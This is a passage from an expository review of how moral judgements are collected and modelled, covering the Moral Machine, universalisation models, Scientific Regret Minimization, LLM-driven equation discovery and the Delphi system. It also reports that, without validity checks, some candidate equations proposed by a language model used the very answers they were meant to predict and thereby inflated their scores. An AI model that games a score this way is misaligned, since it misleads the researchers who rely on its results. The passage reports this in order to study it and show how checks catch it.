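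Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of the objection about wording. In a second study, of 843 Americans, the third option had the car decide who to save and who to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and status (84.7 per cent). But 53.1 per cent preferred to spare people who obeyed the law, and on half of the questions support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study. Awad and colleagues attribute this drop to the new wording, although the second study also used a different kind of sample.

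In a third study, 89.9 per cent of 993 Americans preferred a car that considers only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, to one that also considers personal features such as age, gender and status. This question also lacked an option for people who wanted cars to consider some personal features but not others, for example to protect children but not executives.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished answers from 585,531 Moral Machine users, who had set a slider for each factor after finishing their dilemmas. The most common choice for gender, fitness and social status was the midpoint, which meant equal treatment. For social status, this differed from the users' decisions in the dilemmas, which had favoured high-status characters. For age, most users still favoured the young. Each slider started at a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on their earlier decisions,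 so the starting position may have influenced where they left it.

Both teams found that, when given the option to say so, people usually want cars to ignore gender, fitness and status, but age is harder to settle. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue that "treat them equally" rules out deciding by personal characteristics but does not tell a car what to do instead. Somebody still dies, and the car could comply by staying on course whoever is in the way, choosing at random, or alternating between the two kinds of victim.

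They offered 102 participants each of these rules as the third option. Participants chose staying on course 76 per cent of the time, random choice 67 per cent and alternation 61 per cent. Averaged over the three rules, 90 per cent of answers were impartial about gender and 74 per cent about status, but only 41 per cent about age. In Bigman and Gray's studies, 77 and 61 per cent had wanted cars to ignore age. The newer sample is small, but it suggests that whether most people want cars to ignore age depends on how researchers describe that option.

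### Verbs, scales and compromises

Smaller changes in wording also affect people's judgements. *Moral judgment reloaded*, a validation study of moral dilemmas, describes earlier research in which people judged transgressions more severely when the question used "wrong" or "inappropriate" than when it used "forbidden" or "blameworthy". A model fitted to answers about what is forbidden may therefore underestimate how much people disapprove of an act.

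People also answer differently when asked what they would do instead of what is acceptable. *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas* reports that the probability of a utilitarian answer was 0.43 when participants judged an action and 0.51 when they chose whether to do it. Some participants apparently chose actions that they judged unacceptable.

Unlike a yes-or-no question, a rating scale can record how strongly someone holds a view, but the researcher must decide whether to include a neutral midpoint. *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* reports a study that used a six-point scale with no neutral value to stop people from favouring the middle. The drawback is that a participant who is torn has to lean one way.

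Most dilemmas also rule out compromise. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) set the lives of civilians against those of soldiers and let people choose a compromise, such as sacrificing some of the civilians to save more of the soldiers. Many people did, and their answers passed a demanding test of consistency, which checks whether a person's choices could all come from a single ranking of the possible outcomes. If the researchers had offered only the two extremes, the same people would have looked like either strict utilitarians or strict opponents of sacrifice.

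### Judging a person or a machine

Participants in the Moral Machine judged what a car should do, and their answers may not apply to a human driver. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023), a review of the evidence, reports that people blame a human more for sacrificing one person to save several than for refusing to. When a machine makes the decision, this difference disappears or reverses. A descriptive principle drawn from judgements about a bystander and a trolley therefore needs new evidence before anyone applies it to a driverless car.

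People also blame a self-driving car more than a human driver for a comparable crash. But if a partly automated car and its driver both fail to avoid a pedestrian, people typically blame the driver most. And people seem less outraged when a machine discriminates than when a human does.

Researchers also choose whether participants imagine themselves as passengers, as other road users, or as people who do not know which of these they will be. According to the review, this choice may affect the results. Participants' actual interests may also affect their answers. Experts from the driverless car industry prefer saving passengers more strongly than the general population does, possibly because they feel a duty to their customers.

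### Dilemmas from daily life

Researchers can collect moral questions that people already ask instead of inventing dilemmas. On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", users describe something they have done and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters reply with abbreviations such as NTA ("not the asshole") or YTA ("you're the asshole"). In one example from the magazine Nautilus, a graduate had confronted her brother for proposing at her graduation dinner after she had asked him not to, and commenters judged that she was not in the wrong.

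*A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) analysed 369,161 of these posts and 11 million comments from 2018 to 2021. Three of the researchers read about 400 posts, drafted a list of dilemma types and tested it on another 100. The list has 29 types, including broken promises, privacy violations and "relational omission" (failing to do what someone expects of you in a relationship). Next, 1,227 online participants labelled 5,090 posts and rated how well each label fitted. The researchers trained several language models on these ratings and used the best one to label the remaining posts. At least two participants agreed on a label for 88 per cent of the posts they checked, but this is a fairly loose standard because people could choose as many labels as they liked.

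The posts are mostly about what people owe to those they know. In 44 per cent, someone had done something that another person in the relationship disapproved of, while 36 per cent involved a possible overreaction and 24 per cent involved an omission within a relationship. More than 80 per cent of posts identified someone by their relationship, such as a mother, boyfriend or manager, whereas the characters in the Moral Machine are strangers to the player and to each other.

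Commenters were harshest about cheating and lying. On average, 45 per cent of verdicts on cheating and 43 per cent on lying were negative, after weighting each comment by other users' votes. The figure was 39 per cent for intentional harm and 24 per cent for relational omissions. This does not show that people consider lying worse than violence, because few people ask online whether a serious assault was wrong.

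Reddit's users are young, with 44 per cent aged 18 to 29, and the posts are in English. People who never doubt themselves have little reason to post, and commenters usually hear only one side of the quarrel. To check whether the dilemmas were peculiar to the forum, Yudkin and colleagues asked 510 Americans, selected to match the census, to describe an experience that had made them worry about being in the wrong. The types of dilemma that were common on Reddit also tended to be common in this sample (a correlation of 0.73), although unintended harm was the most common type in the sample. This is good evidence that the list works for Americans in general, but little evidence that it works for other societies. Yudkin and colleagues suspect that obligations to family and friends would feature even more in collectivist societies.

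Everyday cases are also harder to learn from than invented ones. The Moral Machine's program could change a character's age without changing the rest of the dilemma. Posts about mothers differ from posts about boyfriends in many ways besides the relationship, and any of these could explain a difference in the verdicts.

### Features selected in advance

The writer of a vignette has already decided which details matter. The two groups in a Moral Machine dilemma differ almost entirely on the nine factors, so players do not have to work out that age or the traffic lights might be relevant, and they cannot reveal a concern that the designers left out. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) calls the experiment "bad anthropology" because it omits widespread racial and ethnic bias. Bigman and Gray use the same omission to question forced choices. They argue that if players had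 to choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might reveal a racial bias, but this would not mean that people want racist cars.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, argue that prepackaged scenarios do not test an essential part of moral skill. Someone who comes across an injured person in the street has to recognise that the injury matters and the day of the week does not. A typical vignette would mention the injury and leave out the day, so respondents would not have to make that distinction themselves.

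The researchers tested this idea on six language models released in 2024 and early 2025. In the first experiment, the models and a group of non-expert people responded to 12 vignettes, nearly all from published datasets, and 590 assessors compared their responses in pairs. Four of the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were better than the people at identifying the morally relevant features, and none was worse. For the second experiment, the researchers prepared 12 new scenarios with the relevant features buried among irrelevant details. No model did better than the people, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did significantly worse.

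Prepackaging may not explain the whole reversal. The models could have seen the published vignettes during training, and the two experiments used different scenarios and different people. The human responses served only as a benchmark, so the experiments did not measure how prepackaging affects people's judgements. But the criticism of prepackaging also applies to research on people. A study with prepackaged vignettes can estimate how much weight people give to age once they have noticed it, but not how often they would notice it on a busy street.

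### One question in three formats

Suppose a driverless car with failed brakes is heading for a child, and the only alternative is to swerve into an older man in the next lane. The vignette does not mention traffic lights. Researchers put the case to 100 people (the numbers are invented):

- 30 would save the child, who has more life ahead.
- 45 think that age should not count and that the car should protect whoever was crossing legally. If they have to choose without knowing who that was, they choose the child.
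- 25 think that a car should never swerve into someone who was out of danger, whatever their age.

| Format | Answers | Apparent principle |
|---|---|---|
| Choose whom to save: the child or the man | 75 child, 25 man | Save the younger person |
| The same, with the option "treat both lives equally" | 30 child, 70 equally | Ignore age |
| Free text: "What should the car do, and why?" | 45 mention crossing legally, 30 the child's years ahead, 25 not swerving | Protect whoever obeyed the signal |

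All 100 people hold the same views throughout. Yet an equation fitted to the first set of answers would give a large weight to being a child, and one fitted to the second would give it much less. An equation fitted to the third would need a term for the traffic signal, which the vignette never mentioned.

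## Extracting a readable principle from the data

Researchers can look for the principle behind people's judgements by testing a theory against them or by searching them for patterns. Psychologists have done both with readable equations, and researchers have recently begun using language models for parts of this work.

### What if everyone felt free to do that?

Many people think it is wrong not to vote, although a single vote almost never changes the result of a national election. When asked why, they often reply, "What if everybody did that?" In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) turned this reply into a cognitive model. They propose that people sometimes judge an act by imagining what would happen if everyone felt free to do it, a process they call universalisation. Philosophers, most famously Kant, have proposed similar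 ideas as normative principles, but Levine and colleagues treat universalisation as a hypothesis about how people think.

The words "felt free" matter because the model depends on how many people would do something if they saw nothing wrong with it. Levine and colleagues call these people the interested parties. For example, society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, yet nobody thinks dentistry is wrong. People already feel free to become dentists, and this does no harm because few want to.

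They tested the model on threshold problems, in which an act is harmless if a few people do it but harms everyone if many do. Suppose a powerful new fishing hook goes on sale at a lake. One angler can use it without affecting anyone else's catch, but if most anglers use it, the fish will die out. Someone who judges acts by their actual consequences should not object to a single angler using the hook, whereas someone who universalises may object. Armed robbery would be a much less useful test, because every robbery does harm and is wrong under nearly any theory.

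The model uses the same type of curve as the equation for the driverless car:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(τ × [U(0) − U(n)] + β))

P is the probability that a person judges the act acceptable, and n is the number of interested parties. U(n) is how well things go overall if all of them act, and U(0) is how well things go overall if nobody does. τ (tau) sets how strongly the difference between these outcomes affects the verdict, and β (beta) represents any general leaning towards approval or disapproval.

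In an example with invented numbers, 20 people fish in a lake that can sustain up to seven of the new hooks. Each hook makes its user better off by 1 unit. With eight or more hooks, the fish die out and all 20 people are worse off by 1 unit. Let τ be 0.1 and β be −1. If three people are interested, U(3) is 3, the exponent is 0.1 × (0 − 3) − 1 = −1.3, and P is 79 per cent. If ten are interested, U(10) is −20, the exponent is 0.1 × (0 + 20) − 1 = 1, and P falls to 27 per cent.

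Levine and colleagues compared their model with four rivals. An outcome-based model compares the present situation with the situation after one more person acts. A pessimistic version assumes that all the interested parties will go ahead anyway, and asks what difference one more person would make. The same invented numbers give these probabilities that people will find it acceptable for one angler, John, to use the hook when nobody else is going to:

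| Model | 3 interested | 7 interested | 10 interested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalisation | 79% | 85% | 27% |
| Outcome-based | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Pessimistic outcome | 75% | 15% | 73% |

Under the pessimistic model, using the hook is wrong only when seven people are interested, because an eighth hook would destroy the fishery. With ten interested, the fishery would collapse whatever John does. Welfare plays no part in the other two rival models. In the rule-based model, the judgment depends on whether there is a rule against the hook, and in the norm-based model, it depends on how many people seem to disapprove of it.

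### Five studies of universalisation

In the first study, participants read 12 stories about different kinds of wrongdoing and said which of four explanations they found convincing. In 77 per cent of responses to threshold problems, they accepted the explanation that the outcome would be bad if everyone did the same. They accepted "because that harmed someone" in only 20 per cent. But they also accepted the first explanation in 52 per cent of responses to stories such as one person hitting another.

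Since people's stated reasons can be unreliable, the second study looked at their verdicts. Participants read about John, one of 20 holidaymakers at a lake, who asks the other 19 about the new hook and learns that none of them will use it. In one version, they don't want to. In the other, they would like to but have decided against it because they are worried about the fish. John's use of the hook is harmless in both versions, and no rule forbids it. Yet 76 per cent of participants found it acceptable in the first version and only 44 per cent in the second. The two outcome-based models don't predict this difference, and neither does the rule-based one.

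The norm-based model could still explain it, because 19 people holding back may suggest that using the hook is wrong. Levine and colleagues therefore wrote another pair of stories in which the others never use the hook because they are committed to traditional fishing. The two stories differ only in whether widespread use of the hook would wipe out the fish. John's use of the hook was acceptable to 93 per cent of participants when the fish would survive widespread use, and to 51 per cent when they would not.

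The third study tested whose welfare people consider when they judge an act. Some philosophers in the Kantian tradition hold that an act is wrong if it would defeat its own purpose once everyone did it. The researchers described John, who runs a tour boat on a lake and has a new motor oil that would kill the fish if everyone used it. His business does not depend on the fish, so universal use would not defeat his purpose. Acceptance of his using the oil still fell from 71 per cent when the anglers on the lake had no interest in it to 42 per cent when they did. Participants seem to have considered everyone who used the lake.

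In the fourth study, each participant judged six versions of the fishing story, with between 0 and 19 interested parties. The danger zone was between four and seven hooks for some participants and between 10 and 13 for others. Average approval fell fastest where the number of interested parties crossed the danger zone, as the model predicts. But 55 per cent of participants approved of John's act in all six versions and 18 per cent disapproved in all six, so the pattern in the average comes from the remaining 27 per cent, who changed their answers.

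Levine and colleagues fitted their equation to this 27 per cent. They first assumed that welfare stays level up to the danger zone and then collapses. They then replaced this assumption with other participants' ratings of how much better or worse off the anglers would be. The change improved the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, from 621 to 609 (lower is better). This supports the idea that people universalise using their own estimates of the damage. However, the comparison covers only two versions of the same model and excludes the other 73 per cent of participants.

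The ratings also suggest why some people always disapproved. About 15 per cent of raters thought that even one person using the hook would make things worse. Anyone who believes that can condemn John for the actual consequences of his act, without universalising.

The fifth study involved 191 children aged 4 to 11. In one story, Jimmy wants to take a rock from a path for his collection. Children were less likely to say this was okay if all the other children in the story wanted a rock too, even though none of them was going to take one. The effect was fairly small. Of the 180 children who judged two stories, 143 gave the same answer to both, 26 changed their answer in the direction the model predicts, and 11 changed it in the opposite direction.

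This is good evidence that some people universalise in threshold problems. Levine and colleagues claim no more than that, and describe universalisation as one of several ways people make moral judgements. The 27 per cent figure is rough, because the researchers excluded half of that study's 700 recruits for failing control questions. To use the equation, someone must also decide which act everyone would feel free to do. If John uses the hook on 17 July, the rule might be "Everybody may use the hook" or "Everybody may use the hook on 17 July", and the model does not explain how people choose between them.

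### Starting from 15 million decisions

A theory-led study can only find factors that its authors thought to test. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) wanted a systematic way to find factors that nobody had thought of. They used 15.2 million decisions from the Moral Machine experiment about which of two groups of pedestrians an empty driverless car should kill.

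Their starting equation gives each group a value V:

V = (sum of the weights of its members) + (sum of the principles that apply to it)

Each of the 20 types of character has its own weight, so a group of two girls and a dog is worth twice the weight of a girl plus the weight of a dog. Agrawal and colleagues call this part utilitarian. The other part, which they call deontological, has two principles. A group loses value if the car would have to swerve to save it, and also if its members are crossing illegally. The difference between the two groups' values gives a probability, by the same formula as in the equation for the driverless car.

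The utilitarian part alone correctly predicted 71.9 per cent of the decisions the researchers had held back for testing. The two principles alone predicted 63.0 per cent, and the combined equation, with 22 weights, predicted 75.6 per cent.

The researchers then trained a neural network with more than 3,000 adjustable numbers on the same information. It did worse than the equation when trained on only a small part of the data, but it overtook the equation as the dataset grew and ended at 76.8 per cent. The network had evidently found regularities in people's answers that the equation missed, and the researchers next had to identify them.

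### Why the largest errors can mislead

An obvious approach is to list the dilemmas where the equation's prediction is furthest from what people chose, and look for a pattern. Unfortunately, many of those gaps are noise. Let y be the observed share of people who choose to kill one group, f the share that the underlying pattern of judgement would produce, and g the equation's prediction. If y is f plus random noise with variance σ², then:

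average of (y − g)² = average of (f − g)² + σ²

A researcher wants to know the gap between f and g but can only measure the gap between y and g, which includes the noise. Looking at only the largest gaps makes the problem worse, because among a huge number of dilemmas, a few will have extreme noise, and those few will have some of the largest gaps.

In the dilemma at the top of the list, the car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and could swerve into a dog and three cats. According to the data, 99.4 per cent of 649 participants chose to kill the humans, whereas the equation predicted 11.5 per cent. Agrawal and colleagues found 44 similar dilemmas, with equal numbers of humans and pets and no traffic signal, and in those only 11.3 to 25.5 per cent of participants killed the humans. The 99.4 per cent figure was therefore almost certainly an artefact rather than evidence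 of a hidden preference for cats, and the equation's failure to predict it was not a flaw.

They solved this by comparing the equation with the neural network instead of the raw data. Because the network has learned from millions of decisions, one odd result has little influence on it. For the dilemma with the cats, the network predicted 16.8 per cent, close to the equation's figure, so the dilemma no longer counted as an error to investigate.

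Agrawal and colleagues named the method Scientific Regret Minimization because it concentrates on errors that a better theory could have avoided. It works only if the network's errors are small compared with the noise in the data. Researchers cannot check this directly because they do not know the true function f. When the network began to outperform the equation, Agrawal and colleagues took this as a sign that they had enough data.

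### Four rounds of corrections

The equation's predictions differed most from the network's in dilemmas where the car was heading for a human who was crossing illegally and could swerve into an animal that was crossing legally. In one of these, the equation predicted that 70 per cent of people would choose to kill the human, the network predicted 27 per cent, and 30 per cent did. The equation subtracted value from the human for crossing illegally and because saving them required the car to swerve, and together these penalties outweighed the difference in value between a human and a pet.

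People seemed to put humans before animals no matter who was breaking the traffic rules, so the researchers added this principle to the equation. Another group of errors involved old and young pedestrians. Humans against animals and old against young were two of the six contrasts that the Moral Machine's designers had built into the experiment, so the researchers added the other four as well. In later rounds they added contrasts from outside these six, such as doctors against other people, and then combinations of contrasts with the traffic signal and the car's direction.

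| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting equation | 75.6% |
| Round 1: the six built-in contrasts | 76.0% |
| Round 2: further contrasts | 76.4% |
| Round 3: two-way combinations | 76.4% |
| Round 4: three-way combinations | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Ceiling | 80.4% |

Agrawal and colleagues estimated the ceiling on accuracy by finding the most popular answer to each dilemma and counting how many participants had given it. Even this method is wrong for almost a fifth of decisions, because people disagree. It probably overestimates the ceiling slightly, because it uses the same answers for the prediction and the test.

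The final equation matches the network and anyone can read it, but it has more than 200 weights. This helps to show how short a principle of moral judgement can be, at least for these dilemmas. Twenty-two weights account for most of the overall score, and almost 190 more add only 1.2 percentage points. But the overall score understates what the extra terms do in particular cases. In the dilemma with the human crossing illegally, the starting equation was wrong by 40 percentage points.

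A person had to look at the errors and recognise what they had in common. The researchers also tried an automatic method, which started with 1,562 features, including combinations of two or three, and discarded those that made no clear difference. It kept 181 and reached 75.8 per cent, less than the equation did after one round of corrections. A program that combines only two or three features at a time will not find "humans against animals", because this idea, though simple, depends on all the characters in both groups.

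### Testing three effects on new participants

Searching a large dataset can turn up patterns that exist only in that dataset. Agrawal and colleagues therefore picked three effects from their final equation, registered their predictions in advance, and tested them on people recruited from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks.

The first effect concerned criminals. The principle that humans come before animals had improved the equation's predictions overall but made them worse when the human was a criminal, so the researchers gave criminals a separate term. In the new experiment, participants chose between a dog and one of four humans. When the car was heading for a human who was crossing legally, 89 per cent saved an ordinary man, 88 per cent a homeless man and 65 per cent a criminal. Participants saved criminals less often in all 18 planned comparisons.

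Agrawal and colleagues call this dehumanisation, and argue that participants denied criminals a protection they gave to other humans. The experiment alone does not establish that, because people who put a low value on a criminal's life would also save fewer criminals. The case for dehumanisation depends on the larger dataset, where the equation already had a low weight for criminals and still needed the extra term.

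The second effect concerned children. If one group has a child and the other an old person, adding an adult to both should make no difference, because the two adults cancel out in the equation. In the Moral Machine data, however, adding the adults changed people's choices when the child's group was crossing illegally. In one such case, 64 per cent of people saved a boy who was alone, but only 52 per cent saved a boy with a man beside him. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children, but not adults, for breaking traffic rules.

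The researchers predicted a significant difference in four comparisons and found it in three. They predicted no significant difference in another eight, but found one. However, the supplementary table for this experiment gives percentages in the opposite direction, with 64 per cent saving the boy alone and 71 per cent saving him with the adult. Either the columns are in the wrong order or the new participants showed the opposite effect, so this is the least secure of the three findings.

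The third effect appears when there is no traffic signal, so nobody can tell who is crossing legally. When the car was heading for someone whom participants tended to favour, such as a woman or an athlete, they treated the missing signal as halfway between legal and illegal. When it was heading for a man or a large person, they behaved almost as if that person were breaking the law. In one comparison, 14 per cent of participants saved the man when there was no signal, well below the halfway point of 25 per cent. All eight predictions for this effect were correct. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that people want to save one of the two and interpret the missing signal in a way that justifies their preference, which is a form of motivated reasoning.

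These experiments are good evidence that the first and third effects were not accidents of the dataset. But they used the same kind of pictures and forced choice as the Moral Machine, so they cannot rule out that the format produced those effects.

### Smaller networks and moral contexts

Another option is to build a network small enough to examine in detail. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a network with about 104,000 adjustable numbers on a different selection of Moral Machine data. It predicted 77 per cent of decisions correctly. They then gave it 20,000 artificial dilemmas and measured how each character affected its output. Including a pregnant woman in a group raised the probability that the network would favour that group by about 12 percentage points, while including a criminal lowered it by about 10.

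They also looked for where in the network these preferences arise. Sensitivity to criminals appeared mostly in the first of its two layers, and the distinction between humans and animals mostly in the second. They then identified 45 internal units that seemed to carry the overall moral score. When they switched these units off, the network's agreement with that score fell only from 92.1 to 90.8 per cent, so other parts of the network must do most of the computation. The locations could help an engineer remove a particular bias, but they are less useful to a psychologist because people's minds do not have the same two layers.

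The same act can be right in one situation and wrong in another, but the Moral Machine covers only one kind of accident. *Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) presents COMETH, a system built to learn which situations change how people judge an act. The researchers wrote 300 one-sentence scenarios about six types of act, such as stealing, euthanasia and killing to protect someone. They asked 101 people to respond to a selection of these scenarios with blame, support or a neutral answer.

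COMETH works in three steps. First, a language model reduces each scenario to its main act, so that different descriptions of stealing are grouped together. Second, a program sorts the scenarios about each act by how people judged them, into groups that Morlat and colleagues call moral contexts. A scenario joins an existing context if its mix of blame, neutral and supportive answers is close enough to that context's, and otherwise starts a new one. Third, a language model lists yes-or-no features that the scenarios in each context share, and the program learns a weight for each feature. Given a new scenario, COMETH uses these weights to choose a context and predicts that context's most common answer.

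In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. About 59 per cent of participants supported him and 18 per cent blamed him. The program placed the scenario in a context with almost the same level of support, and the feature weights pointed to the same context. But the language model marked the feature "armed attacker" as present, although the scenario doesn't describe the stranger as armed. The weights are easy to read, but they depend on how a language model interprets the story, and its interpretation may include details that the participants never saw.

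COMETH's predictions matched the most common human answer about 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 30 per cent when Morlat and colleagues asked the same language models for a verdict directly. They used three freely downloadable models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-Next-80B. Random guessing among the three possible answers would be right a third of the time, so the 30 per cent baseline was easy to beat. The human answers are also noisy, because only about 17 people judged each scenario.

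### Equations written by language models

Scientific Regret Minimization has two practical drawbacks. It needs enough data to train a good neural network, and someone has to read through the errors until a pattern emerges. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025) calls this second step the "method of staring" and uses the language model Qwen3-32B to do it instead. It also replaces the new network with Centaur, an AI model that had already learned from people's choices in many psychology experiments.

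They tested the method on a task in which people judge which of two products is better. Four experts, whose reliability ranges from 90 to 60 per cent, approve or disapprove of each product. The method starts with a simple equation, such as one that adds up the experts' ratings, and fits it to people's choices. It then finds the choices that Centaur predicts clearly better than the equation does and sends them to Qwen3-32B with the equation's code. Qwen3-32B rewrites the code, and the cycle repeats.

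After five cycles, the best equation had an AIC of 71.73, slightly better than Centaur's 72.5. The average was 80.72. The best equations gave extra weight to the most reliable expert without ignoring the others. *Centaur* (2024), which introduced the model, describes a similar exercise on the same task and notes that the dataset had fewer than a hundred participants, far too few for the original method.

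This would be very useful for moral psychology, where most studies are much smaller than the Moral Machine, but Binz and colleagues tested it only on product choices. It also relies heavily on the reference model. If Centaur doesn't capture some pattern in people's answers, the equation won't be corrected for it.

Agrawal and colleagues defended the human step as a safeguard, because a researcher can reject a feature that improves the score but makes no psychological sense. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) describes a system, DisCo, that works without this human step. A language model proposes hundreds of candidate equations for how people plan, learn or remember. One component rejects candidates that break basic rules, for example by using a person's actual choice to "predict" that same choice. Another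 removes redundant parameters.

When Kwon and colleagues switched off both of DisCo's checks for one version of the planning task, 17.8 per cent of the accepted candidate equations gave different predictions from identical inputs, and 2.5 per cent used the answer they were supposed to predict. Yet the average score fell from 221 to 158 (lower is better), so someone who looked only at the score would have thought the equations were much better. GeCCo, an earlier system without these checks, produced a valid final equation in only three of five runs on each task, while DisCo did so in every run.

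Checks like these can catch cheating, but they can't establish which of two valid equations is true. In the learning task, people repeatedly choose among three options, and the best option changes from time to time. In the standard equation, people learn at different rates from good and bad results. DisCo found an equation that fits better, in which people learn from both at the same rate but gradually forget about options they haven't chosen. The new equation predicts that the longer people ignore an option, the slower they will be to return to it, which an experiment could test.

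### What a readable equation can get wrong

Readable weights can mislead when taken one at a time. In the final equation from Agrawal and colleagues, a man has a weight of 0.339 and a dog 0.333, but the preference for humans is in a separate term, worth 1.034, which applies only when humans are on one side and animals on the other. The equation from their automatic search gives a man 0.692 and a dog 0.152. The two equations describe the same decisions with similar accuracy, so neither pair of weights directly measures how much people value a man or a dog.

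A more basic worry is that people may not add up weights at all. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a donated kidney. Participants said which facts about patients mattered to them, then chose between pairs of patients, explaining their reasons as they went.

Half of them did something that a simple weighted sum cannot represent, such as applying a threshold. For example, some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. One participant, comparing one child losing a parent with two, said that "the suffering is enormous in both situations". For others, the importance of one fact depended on another, so dependents counted only if they were young. Some participants based their decision on a single fact, such as years of life gained, while others counted the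 points in each patient's favour.

Suppose an equation gives a patient 0.5 points for each dependent. It then favours a patient with three dependents over a patient with one by 1 point, but a person who only considers whether a patient has any dependents would see no difference. The equation and the person will agree when one patient has dependents and the other has none. If a study contains mostly pairs like this, the equation will score highly even though it is wrong.

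These interviews also have limits, because people's accounts of their reasoning may be incomplete or invented after the fact. When Keswani and colleagues asked about various strategies, many participants said assigning weights best described their thinking, but they could not say what the weights were. Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about what mattered while explaining it, which is a problem for any equation that assumes fixed preferences.

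Some of the same researchers then built equations that allow for thresholds. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) fitted a separate model to each person's kidney decisions. The model first transforms each fact, for instance by turning the number of dependents into something close to yes or no, and then combines the results. One participant's model showed two patterns that a standard weighted sum missed: a first dependent mattered much more than a second, and extra years of life counted only for patients with no dependents.

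The improvement in prediction was tiny. In a study with 15 participants, the new model and the weighted sum both predicted 90 per cent of choices correctly. In another with 40 participants, the new model predicted 90 per cent and the weighted sum 89 per cent. Cousins and colleagues also created artificial decision-makers whose rules they knew. One gave a patient a point each for gaining more years of life than the other patient, having any dependents and having waited more than six years, with some random noise added. The new model recovered the thresholds and predicted 76 per cent of the choices, while the weighted sum predicted 74 per cent without recovering them.

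With real people, nobody knows the rule in advance, and a difference of two percentage points is a weak reason to prefer one equation to another. It would be more informative to ask people about cases where the equations disagree, such as a patient with one dependent and an otherwise identical patient with three.

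## What cannot be learned from moral data alone

Models of car accidents or kidney allocation apply to only one kind of case. In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi, a far more ambitious system, online. Delphi predicts whether people would approve of almost any everyday act described in a sentence, and visitors soon sent it more than four million queries. Because it learned from so many moral judgements, its failures may reveal limits that even more judgements would not remove.

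### How Delphi works

For *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues took a language model with 11 billion parameters, already trained on common-sense questions, and trained it further on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million examples. Each example pairs a description, such as "running the blender at 5am", with a verdict from online workers, such as "it's rude". Many of the situations came from the advice column "Dear Abby" and from Reddit, including the "Am I the Asshole?" forum. The workers were mainly white, educated Americans.

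The collection contains fewer separate judgements than its size suggests. According to an earlier paper on the project, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), about 1.45 million of the examples come from one older dataset of 292,000 rules of thumb. The researchers expanded these rules into more examples by turning statements into questions, adding details of the situation, and reversing verdicts to create statements that Delphi should reject.

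Delphi classifies a described act as positive, negative or "discretionary" (up to the individual) and adds a short phrase such as "it's irresponsible". It answers yes or no to a general statement such as "women cannot be scientists".

Delphi's answers agreed with the workers' judgements 92.8 per cent of the time on examples it had not seen during training. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, scored 60.2 per cent, or 82.8 per cent after seeing some sample answers. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 79.5 per cent without samples. These comparisons favour Delphi, which had trained on more than a million examples from the same collection. The scoring was also fairly lenient, because each written answer only had to seem plausible to two of three workers.

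Delphi was often good at taking context into account. Its verdict was "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child. In 259 specially written situations, adding context always moved Delphi's verdict in the same direction as people's, and the size of the change also matched in 74.5 per cent of cases.

Some of Delphi's mistakes were bizarre. It labelled practising the drums "okay" at 12:00 and 12:15 but "rude" at 12:30, and it labelled committing genocide "okay" if it created jobs. It also classed eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there consider it unclean.

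To measure social bias in Delphi, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, producing statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted every rejection as an error. Delphi rejected 1.3 per cent of the statements overall, but 6.07 per cent of those about groups defined by wealth or class. It rejected none about gender or sexual orientation. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall error rate fell to 0.2 per cent. Some of the original errors may therefore have occurred because many people are denied their rights in practice. But with the new wording, Delphi still rejected some rights for homeless people and people from North Korea.

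### The dispute over Delphi

Within weeks, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) objected in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that some of Delphi's verdicts were not moral ones. Delphi's answer to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is sensible health advice, but a person who does this has not wronged anyone.

Like LaCroix, Talat and colleagues object to treating average opinion as a moral answer. In 1907 the scientist Francis Galton reported that the average of a crowd's guesses at the weight of an ox was very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues argue that morality is different because there is no scale to check the answer against. Their example is prejudice against Roma people, which most people share in some parts of Europe. A model trained on judgements from those places could learn the prejudice and present it as common sense.

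Their central complaint was that Delphi's makers described it as a model of what people think, but its output was prescriptive. An answer such as "It's wrong" is a moral verdict, whatever Delphi's makers intended, and nobody is answerable for it. A person can argue with a neighbour who condemns them, but the workers whose judgements trained Delphi do not know how the system uses those judgements.

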